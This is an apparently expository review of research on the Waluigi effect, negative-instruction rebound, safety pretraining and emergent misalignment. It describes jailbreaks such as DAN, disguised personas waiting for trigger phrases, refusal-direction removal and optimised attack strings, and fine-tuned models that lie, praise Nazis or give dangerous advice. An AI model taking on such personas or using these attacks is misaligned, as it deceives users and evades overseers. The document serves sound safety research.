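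A commenter on the post answered with a small model in which a luigi always outputs A, a waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi. After ten As, the probability of a waluigi is 1/1,025, and the chance of ever seeing a B has fallen below 0.1%. A long run of good behaviour is therefore evidence of a good character, and a change to bad behaviour is not inevitable.

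Another commenter replied that a model can use only a limited amount of text. If it uses only the last ten outputs, the probability of a waluigi never falls below 1/1,025. Each new output then has about one chance in 2,050 of being a B, so a B will eventually appear. The conjecture therefore holds when the model uses very few past outputs, but if it uses the last 100, a B takes about $2.5\times10^{30}$ outputs to appear on average.

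Nardo accepted part of the criticism and conceded that the turn is not inevitable, since the conversation could instead get stuck in another state, such as repeating one word forever. Nardo also suggested that the surviving waluigis would be better at pretending, each waiting for its own trigger phrase. Polite replies would then be no evidence against them, but nothing would make them reveal themselves without the trigger.

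The premise that a kind character never makes a rude remark is too strong as well, since kind people sometimes lose their temper and apologise. Models can also return to their earlier character, as Qwen did after acting as an insider-trading broker in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

### Objections to the 2023 evidence

Apart from Bing Chat's Sydney persona, the evidence for the effect consisted mainly of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. The best known, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), told ChatGPT to play a rebellious character without restrictions. These anecdotes show that users could reach a bad persona, but not that training had made it easier to reach. Commenters also pointed out that Bing Chat may have had little or no RLHF, in which case its hostility may have come from too little training rather than from a side effect of training.

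Nardo also argued that RLHF can't remove a well-disguised waluigi, because it gives the same answers as the luigi and earns the same reward. One commenter replied that if the rewards are equal, training won't strengthen the waluigi relative to the luigi either. Suppose the mixture starts with 50% luigis, 5% disguised waluigis and 45% openly rude characters. If training removes only the rude ones, the waluigis' share rises to about 9%, but their ratio to the luigis stays at one to ten, and the total share of bad characters falls from 50% to about 9%.

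Later training made many models harder to jailbreak. OpenAI blocked the original DAN prompt, and the Qwen model that Merzouk and colleagues trained resisted nearly all the jailbreaks they tried. Models also became more capable over the same period, which made them better at following strange instructions and playing any character, including a villain. Comparing older and newer chatbots therefore can't isolate the effect of training one trait.

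### Replies from theory

One reply is that resistance to known attacks doesn't rule out others. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the bad component before any prompt. Each sentence typical of the bad component shifts the mixture toward it. If $\beta$ is the average shift in the log-odds per sentence, the two components are about equally likely after

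$$n\approx\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

sentences. With $\alpha$ at one in 1,000 and $\beta=1$, this takes about seven sentences. If training cuts $\alpha$ to one in a million, it takes about 14. But if training also makes the two components easier to tell apart and doubles $\beta$, the answer is seven again. A model could then misbehave a thousand times less often by default and be no harder to turn.

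This is a more careful version of Nardo's idea. Wolf and colleagues report preliminary signs that RLHF makes bad behaviour more distinguishable, but leave the question to later work. They also note that models without alignment training are easy to provoke into bad behaviour, which is the opposite of what the Waluigi effect predicts. Their proof shows that a misaligning prompt exists for any behaviour that still has some probability after training, but not that training makes the prompt shorter. The proof also assumes that the model reweights fixed components as it reads, whereas post-training might teach it to refuse when it reads a string of malicious sentences.

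In their opinion article *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) argue that a model needs a sense of bad to have a sense of good, and that a sharper contrast between the two is easier to invert. This fits Braun's finding that cleaner separation goes with more reliable steering, but Braun compared different behaviours, not one model before and after alignment.

The paper's most concrete example involves a second model. ChatGPT refused to rewrite a sentence so that it justified Russia's attack on Ukraine, but it readily rewrote a justifying sentence to remove the justification. Someone could collect many such pairs, swap each input with its output, and train another model to add propaganda to ChatGPT's answers. A better-aligned ChatGPT would supply better pairs. ChatGPT itself would never have taken on the opposite persona, so this is a risk from alignment but not a Waluigi effect.

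Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a waluigi mathematically. They write a model's probability for an outcome $o$ as a weighted product of components:

$$P(o)\propto\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The $\beta_i$ are weights that sum to 1, and one component is Luigi. If Luigi's weight rises while the model's overall behaviour has to stay nearly the same, the other weights must change to offset it. In the simplest case, Waluigi's preferences are the exact opposite of Luigi's and behaviour must not change at all. Adding 0.1 to Luigi's weight then means adding 0.1 to Waluigi's and taking 0.2 from a component with no preferences.

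The result requires behaviour to stay nearly the same, but alignment training exists to change behaviour. If the model may move as far as Luigi's extra weight pushes it, Waluigi doesn't have to grow. Other components that agree with Luigi could also lose weight, which would offset Luigi's gain without Waluigi growing. The special case that Lee and colleagues single out can't produce a growing Waluigi. In that case, Waluigi is the only component opposed to Luigi and no other component loses weight, so any weight that Luigi gains has to come from Waluigi.

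The same paper also supports the hope that modelling a bad persona makes it easier to suppress. For the same amount of change to the original model, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. This result is approximate and holds only for small changes. Lee and colleagues caution that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for parts of a probability model, which need not correspond to personas inside a real model.

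### Telling a model what not to mention

If rules imply rule-breakers, then forbidding something in a prompt should make it more likely. This prediction is easier to test than the general idea. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, which they call ironic rebound. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

Early image generators had a severe version of the problem. In *Do not think about pink elephant!*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion to draw an abstract idea, such as despair, without a particular object, such as a cat. That object appeared in 75.5% of the pictures. In CLIP, the kind of text encoder they analysed, the vector for "A not B" was much more similar to the vectors for A and B added together (0.79) than to A minus B (0.27). The word "not" had little effect, so the prompt worked almost like a request for both. Naming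 another object to draw instead reduced the failure rate to 51.8%.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave language models 5,000 prompts of the form "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They measured how probable the forbidden word was as the next token. Across nine open models, it was generally more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of other text. This rebound was strongest when the other text was on the same topic and weakest when it was repetitive.

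Mann and colleagues describe rebound as stronger and longer-lasting in mid-sized models than in small ones, with GPT-OSS-20B as an exception. Their regression gives each model's average rebound relative to Bloom-560M.

| Model | Parameters, in billions | Difference from Bloom-560M, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.1 | −3.4 |
| LFM2-350M | 0.35 | −4.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.41 | −4.8 |
| Bloom-560M | 0.56 | 0 |
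| OPT-2.7B | 2.7 | −2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | −1.6 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 | +0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −10.7 |

The strength of the rebound is at most loosely related to model size. Bloom, with about half a billion parameters, has nearly the strongest rebound, and the two 20-billion-parameter models are at opposite ends of the range. Training may matter more than size, since the two models with the weakest rebound, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were both trained to follow instructions. But Qwen3-14B was too, and its rebound is fairly strong.

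The study also found that rebound lasted longer in models that distinguished more sharply between neutral and negative statements about a concept (a correlation of about 0.44). This result is the most relevant to personas because it tentatively suggests that a better representation is harder to suppress, though it is based on only nine models.

A more basic difficulty is that "do not mention sheep" contains the word "sheep". Language models tend to repeat recent words, so the word could become more likely even if the model handled "not" correctly. The study's neutral prompts leave out the whole instruction, so they can't separate the effect of the prohibition from the effect of the word. A control prompt that mentions sheep without forbidding the word would separate them. In Llama 3 8B, Mann and colleagues found some attention heads that raised the forbidden word's probability and slightly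 more heads that lowered it, which suggests that copying the word competes with obeying the instruction.

The study also measured probabilities instead of finished replies. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested finished replies using 194 cards from the Italian version of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using five obvious related words. The table shows the share of descriptions that broke no rules.

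| Condition | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list of forbidden words | 34.0% | 24.7% | Between 24.7% and 34.0% |
| List in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Software blocks the words in advance | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Steering away from the words | 55.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

Naming the forbidden words made both models far less likely to use them. It also worked much better than steering without mentioning the words in the prompt. The improvement with reasoning suggests that models do better when they can check an answer before giving it.

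The two results can both be true. A Taboo card lists words that a description would naturally include, so prohibiting them can prevent many uses. Prohibiting a word that was already very unlikely, like "pink elephant" in an answer about taxes, can prevent almost nothing and may make the word slightly more likely. For an assistant that rarely flatters anyone, a long list of flattering phrases to avoid could therefore do more harm than good, though neither study tested this.

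Mentioning a word is also different from adopting a persona. "I won't flatter you" mentions flattery, and an honest reply about the weak story could quote a flattering review to disagree with it. A persona is a pattern across many sentences and situations, while a rebound in one word can come from a few attention heads that copy recent text. Cruelty also needs no particular vocabulary, so a model could avoid every insult and still be cruel.

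### The missing experiment

The closest thing to a direct test, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used fine-tuning instead of prompts. It trained copies of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (either favourable film reviews or safe answers), then trained each copy on 100 to 2,000 negative examples. The copies with more positive training had better scores at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. Scores also fell faster at first for larger models and models with more pretraining.

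At face value, this is what the Waluigi effect predicts. Ji and colleagues instead attribute it to the models returning to what they learned in pretraining, which involves much more data than alignment. They compare this to a stretched spring. The comparison explains a rapid fall that then levels off, but doesn't obviously explain why the copies with the most positive training end up below the others, since they should all return to the same resting point.

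*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the reversal mainly to examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions are furthest from the training target. The rapid fall may therefore have an ordinary cause. The more firmly a model has learned to be safe, the harder each unsafe example pushes it away from that behavior. If the model gives the target token probability $p$, the push on that token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01.

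Comparisons between models with more and less alignment training are evidence against this argument. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about models that become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, Evans asked whether this was a Waluigi effect that depends on RLHF. He answered no, because base models also became misaligned, and more so than instruction-tuned models under the same test. OpenAI likewise found a stronger effect in a version of o3-mini that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests than in versions that had. The models differ in more than one trait, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of alignment training, but neither suggests that it makes the bad persona easier to reach.

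Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would mean training a model on one trait and measuring how easily prompts bring out the opposite, compared with a copy without that training. Even the experiment by Ji and colleagues lacked such a copy, since every model in it was trained on at least 1,000 positive examples. A good test would also include a copy trained on the same amount of unrelated data, to separate the effect of the trait from the general effects of training. If Nardo is right, a model trained to be kind should need less prompting than either copy to become cruel, but not to adopt an unrelated persona, such as a pirate.

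## Pretraining on examples of the unwanted behaviour

Developers usually try to remove harmful text before pretraining because they expect a model trained on less cruelty to write less of it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters that removed "not safe for work" content from a new language model's training text. But a model may also need training on cruel text to recognise it, and some researchers argue for leaving such text in, or even adding more. Pretraining experiments can test this idea more directly than anyone has tested the Waluigi effect, because researchers can train copies of one model that differ mainly in how much of the unwanted behaviour their training text contains.

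### Why a rare concept may be hard to suppress

A language model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for some concepts have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. If a model was trained on little toxic text, its direction for toxicity might overlap heavily with its direction for something more common, such as slang. Steering away from toxicity would then remove slang too, and steering strongly enough to remove all the toxicity might ruin the model's output.

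Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure this overlap. They define the entanglement of a feature, meaning one of the things a network represents, as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature:

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1. If toxicity and slang have a cosine of 0.8, removing 10 units of toxicity also removes 8 units of slang. With a cosine of 0.2, it removes only 2. The definition uses the absolute value because two features that point in exactly opposite directions lie on the same line, so changing one always changes the other. If kindness and cruelty were the two ends of one direction, they would be completely entangled by this measure, and a researcher who reverses a steering vector hopes that they are.

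Some entanglement is unavoidable. With $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, where $N$ is larger than $M$, the most entangled feature has an entanglement of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

Li and colleagues trained a tiny network with four dimensions on sequences that contained 12 features, for which this lower bound is $\sqrt{8/44}\approx0.43$. The sequences came from three sources, and the researchers varied the amount of data from one of them. When that source was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As they added data from it, the entanglement of its features fell close to the average for the other features, about 0.8. The entanglement of all the features remained far above the lower bound.

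### Adding 4chan posts to clean text

To see whether the same thing happens with toxicity, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They trained every version on the same amount of clean web text, about 20 billion tokens, and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, in steps from 0% to 25%. The versions with more toxic text therefore also trained for longer.

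They looked for a clearer representation of toxicity by training a probe on each attention head, but only in the 0% and 25% versions. Average accuracy was only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher with toxic data, but more heads reached unusually high accuracy. This matters because inference-time intervention, the steering method they used, acts only on the heads whose probes are most accurate.

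The table compares the clean version with the 10% version. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each model's text from 0 to 100. The ToxiGen prompts include hateful statements about 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished text chosen to draw out toxic completions. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means worse predictions.

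| Intervention | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
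| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the model pretrained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With a prompt or steering, it was less toxic than the clean model, so the unwanted behaviour had become easier to suppress.

Part of the 10% model's advantage arises because the same nominal steering strength degrades it more than the clean model. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 10% model with strong steering of the clean model, since their losses are nearly the same. In that comparison, the 10% model is still much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). At the weak setting, where the losses are also close, it is better on both.

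With steering, adding more toxic data reduced toxicity only up to about 10%. Beyond that, toxicity rose again but stayed below the clean model's. The best amount depends on the method. After DPO, the ToxiGen score fell from 38.9 with no toxic data to 27.5 at 10% and 26.9 at 15%, then rose to 29.3 at 20%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on good answers, barely benefited from toxic data. Its best score was 37.5, compared with 39.3 for the clean model.

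The entanglement explanation doesn't easily account for this turning point. If a clearer direction were all that mattered, the 25% model, which had the better probes, should have been at least as easy to steer as the 10% model, though Li and colleagues report no probe results for the 10% model. Perhaps the growing tendency to write toxic text eventually outweighs the gain from a clearer direction, but the experiment doesn't test this.

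They also attacked the models with strings of characters that a program had optimised to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of prompts for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model, so toxic pretraining gave no protection by itself. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, but with only 200 prompts, this difference could be chance. They steered the models only away from toxicity, so the results don't show whether the clearer direction would also make the model easier to push toward it.

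### Documents about misaligned AIs

Toxic forum posts reveal little about how an AI assistant behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the assistant persona more directly by changing the text about AI in models' training data. They were concerned about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model trained on many accounts of AIs that deceive people or seek power behaves the same way when told that it is an AI.

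The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality material, a stage called midtraining. One model was trained on unfiltered text, and another on text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

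Each test question describes a dilemma and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the current AI's goals. The researchers generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, and held out another 1,503 questions based on a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after identical post-training with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The post-trained models had a system prompt with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

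| Pretraining data | Base model, article questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Before post-training, the misaligned-AI documents raised the rate on the article questions from 45% to 51% and made no real difference on the held-out ones. Guessing would give 50%, so this model had not clearly adopted a misaligned persona. The aligned-AI documents lowered the rate on the article questions to 9% and also lowered it on the held-out ones. Filtering lowered the rate too, but by much less.

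After post-training, the model that had read about misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, 21% of the time against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, as in the 4chan experiment. But they trained only one model of each kind, and their margins of error reflect different wordings of the prompts, not different training runs. The safety examples in post-training also dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests from users, so it is unclear how they would have targeted power-seeking by an AI.

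The harm did persist through post-training when the misaligned-AI documents came only late in training. Adding them only during midtraining raised the base model's rate on the article questions to 67%, and adding them in a short extra stage after midtraining raised it to 73.5%. After post-training, both models were at about 42%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

Recency doesn't explain this difference. The midtraining-only model and the model trained on misaligned-AI documents throughout received the same amount of them during midtraining. The second model had also been trained on about ten times as many earlier, yet it ended up far less misaligned. Early exposure may protect a model against the same material later, or this run may have been unusual. The second model's misalignment fell sharply at the start of midtraining even though the share of misaligned-AI documents had not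 changed, and Tice and colleagues have no explanation for the drop. Until someone repeats the experiment, it would be risky to add such documents in the hope that post-training will make use of them.

### The aligned documents describe the opposite too

The aligned-AI documents also explain why the AI avoided the misaligned action, and many describe the AI considering such an action and deciding against it. The model was therefore trained on a lot of text about deception and power-seeking, always in connection with an AI that rejected them. The misaligned-AI documents cover the same dilemmas in similar numbers, about 2,800 per question, but in them the AI makes the opposite choice. The gap between 9% and 51% is therefore good evidence that the AI's choice matters more than how often the subject comes up.

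Removing the natural discussion of AI made little difference once the aligned-AI documents were present. It lowered the base model's rate on the article questions from 9% to 4%, and the post-trained model's rate from 9% to 7%.

Tice and colleagues also tried another kind of positive example, fiction in which an AI is a loyal and kind companion, including rewritten classics. It worked much less well than their main documents. They suggest that this is because many of the tokens go to plot and scenery, and because the stories rarely involve the high-stakes choices in the test. The stories may also have contained fewer rejected temptations, but they differ from the main documents in too many other ways to tell whether that matters. A better comparison would keep the main documents' dilemmas and good choices but remove every mention of the alternative.

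Better default behaviour also didn't make the bad persona harder to bring out by fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips, all four became broadly misaligned, and no kind of pretraining consistently reduced the effect. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on nearly 1.9 million conversations covering Python programming and multiple-choice questions hardly changed the models' rates of misaligned choices.

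Such an effect does not always last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. After fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, the advantage had disappeared. They trained a finished model on the documents, using a method that trains relatively few parameters, which may have made the new values easier to lose.

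### Replacing harmful text with a better account of it

The 4chan experiment mainly changed frequency, the amount of bad text a model reads. The two sets of AI documents kept frequency about the same and changed the framing, how the text presents the behaviour. An experiment in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) suggests that framing can help even without the original bad text.

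The researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and had a language model rewrite the harmful ones. In one example, a page about a postcard of a lynching becomes a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The model turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, then wrote short moral lessons based on those conversations. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data, gave them safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning.

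| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Reading only safe pages made the model slightly worse, probably because it had less experience of what harmful requests look like. Filtering improved the model in Tice and colleagues' study, but their filter removed text about treacherous AIs. That leaves a model with fewer bad examples of how an AI behaves, which could improve the assistant persona, whereas removing text about violence or fraud may make it harder for the model to tell that a user is asking for help with them.

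Rewriting doesn't always make a model safer. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, in which it is acceptable to say that a drug causes heart failure but harmful to tell someone which drug to use to cause it. They removed every harmful statement from a small model's training data. After safety training, writing the start of the model's reply for it still led to a harmful answer in 30.6% of cases, because the model could work backwards from the acceptable statements. When they instead rewrote the harmful statements as warnings, the rate was 43.0%, because a warning that a drug is dangerous still reveals which drug it is.

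Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. This result applies more to knowledge than to character, since cruelty doesn't require secret knowledge, but it shows that a model can acquire unwanted behaviour without reading an example of it.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) keeps harmful text in the pretraining data and adds comments from a good character. The researchers inserted short first-person reflections, based on a constitution, into about 10% of the documents, half of them harmful and half harmless. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way from the start followed the constitution better than models trained on ordinary or filtered text, and chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas not covered in training.

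In smaller versions of the experiment, training on third-person reflections improved answers to questions about the constitution little more than training without reflections, so the benefit seems to depend on a character who holds the values. Results were also weaker when the reflections covered only harmful documents or only harmless ones, and when the harmful documents were kept as context but the model wasn't trained to predict them. Both the harmful text and the good character's response to it therefore seem to contribute. Each of these results comes from a single run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The larger model's improvement on moral dilemmas depended on post-training that used the same style of reflection.

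### Labelling good and bad text

A label marks which kind of text the model is reading without changing the text itself. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), a classifier scored each sentence for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model a mixture of good and bad text, like the one Wolf and colleagues describe. With the markers, the model learns the two parts separately, and the user gets the good part by starting with the "good" marker. If 5% of the sentences that could follow some opening are abusive, an ordinary model will write an abusive one about 5% of the time. An ideal labelled model given the "good" marker would write almost none, though it would still have learned grammar and facts from the abusive sentences. Anyone able to insert the "bad" marker could presumably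 get abuse instead.

In models with 124 million parameters, labelling lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It gave a better combination of low toxicity and general ability than filtering did. Adding the labels during pretraining also worked much better than adding them only in fine-tuning.

Other labelling methods had mixed results. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* compares its approach with two methods that attach a toxicity score or a description such as "non-toxic" to the pretraining text. They lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, but the Real Toxicity Prompts score only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. The model pretrained on 10% toxic data did better on both tests with weak steering, although its pretraining text had no labels. A model can therefore learn a usable distinction between good and bad text without them.

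Labels can also help catch harmful text while a model is writing it. Maini and colleagues scattered a warning marker through harmful passages in pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search procedure compares several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker. Together with the rewritten data, this reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded to about 8%. In the artificial drug world of *Beyond Safe Data*, adding regular "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts to the filtered text cut the rate from 30.6% to 7.6% without lowering accuracy on harmless questions. An "unsafe" verdict also ends the reply, so some of this improvement may come from stopping bad answers early rather than from changing what the model tends to write.

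Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that representing the difference between safe and harmful text more clearly doesn't always make a model behave more safely. They added the same kinds of rewritten and labelled text from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or not at all. The earlier they started, the better a probe could separate safe text from harmful text. But when base models generated text in the usual way, the safest were those whose training included the added text from 20% or 60% onward. Starting early was best only with the search procedure that uses the warning marker. The base model that had read only safe text was the least safe in ordinary use.

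A clear representation might also help an attacker. When Minder and colleagues removed the direction in the activations that controls refusal, all their models became vulnerable to harmful requests, and those trained with reflections lost the most resistance. They suggest that better alignment may have produced a sharper representation of harm, which an attacker can find and exploit, as West and Aydin argue. But the models trained with reflections also had more resistance to lose, so the size of the drop is weak evidence for that explanation. When the reflections had been present from the start of pretraining, the models' better choices in moral dilemmas largely survived the same attack.

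## How coherent the opposite persona is

The main evidence on how coherent an unwanted persona can be comes from emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. The training data don't describe the broader character, so any coherence it has must come mostly from what the model learned before fine-tuning.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

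Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws that the users hadn't asked for and the answers didn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

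Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code isn't enough to cause the effect. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not become broadly misaligned either, although later tests found misalignment in them when the prompt contained cues from the training data. Inserting a flaw at the user's request implies much less about the assistant's character than inserting one secretly.

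How often the misbehaviour appears depends heavily on the questions and the model. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and researchers usually count a reply as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. GPT-4o's rate was about 20% on eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues had selected those questions for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, cite reported rates of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

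Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both of their training runs. Models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment (a correlation of −0.60). The Waluigi effect roughly predicts this, but a model with a high score also has more room to drop, and they caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

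### The toxic-persona feature

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a bad character that the model learned in pretraining. Flawed code is evidence about who is writing. Suppose a model gives 99% weight to a helpful assistant and 1% to a saboteur, and the saboteur is 50 times as likely to write a flawed answer. One flawed answer raises the saboteur's share to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. The saboteur also lies and gives dangerous advice, so those behaviours become more likely too. Fine-tuning may have a similar effect, although it adjusts parameters and doesn't literally perform this calculation.

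Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. Training on incorrect advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, also caused broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly.

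They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning.

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's middle-layer activations, which gave them a list of 2.1 million features.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and looked for features that caused misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the replies incoherent.
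4. They subtracted the most effective features from the misaligned models, and examined the texts in which each feature was most active.

This left ten features. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced replies in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. This is much better evidence than a correlation alone, because strengthening or weakening the feature changed the models' behaviour.

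In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought it close to its original level in misaligned ones. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, as the persona explanation predicts.

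The ten features do not all describe the same bad character, though. Several concern sarcasm or satire, and the features have different effects. Strengthening the toxic-persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. Wang and colleagues also found that no fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

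The misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code, and the misalignment rate fell to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous reply. The same amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. But in a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. So retraining had removed most of the broad misaligned persona, but some of the original habit of writing insecure code remained.

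*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests caution about such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to erase misalignment almost at once, but this was mainly due to a difference in response length. After the researchers removed this difference, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Why training doesn't stop at the narrow behaviour

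A model could fit the training data by learning to write insecure code and changing nothing else. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that a narrow solution of this kind exists, but that they had to penalise changes on other subjects to get it. They compared the two solutions on three measures:

- **Loss.** The general solution fitted the training data better.
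- **Stability.** It lost less of its fit when they perturbed it.
- **Influence on pretraining text.** It had a larger effect on the model's predictions for ordinary text, which suggests that the model already used this direction.

Ordinary training therefore tends toward general misalignment, because that reduces the loss more easily. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for runs that fit the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples, which supports this explanation, though other training methods might still produce one.

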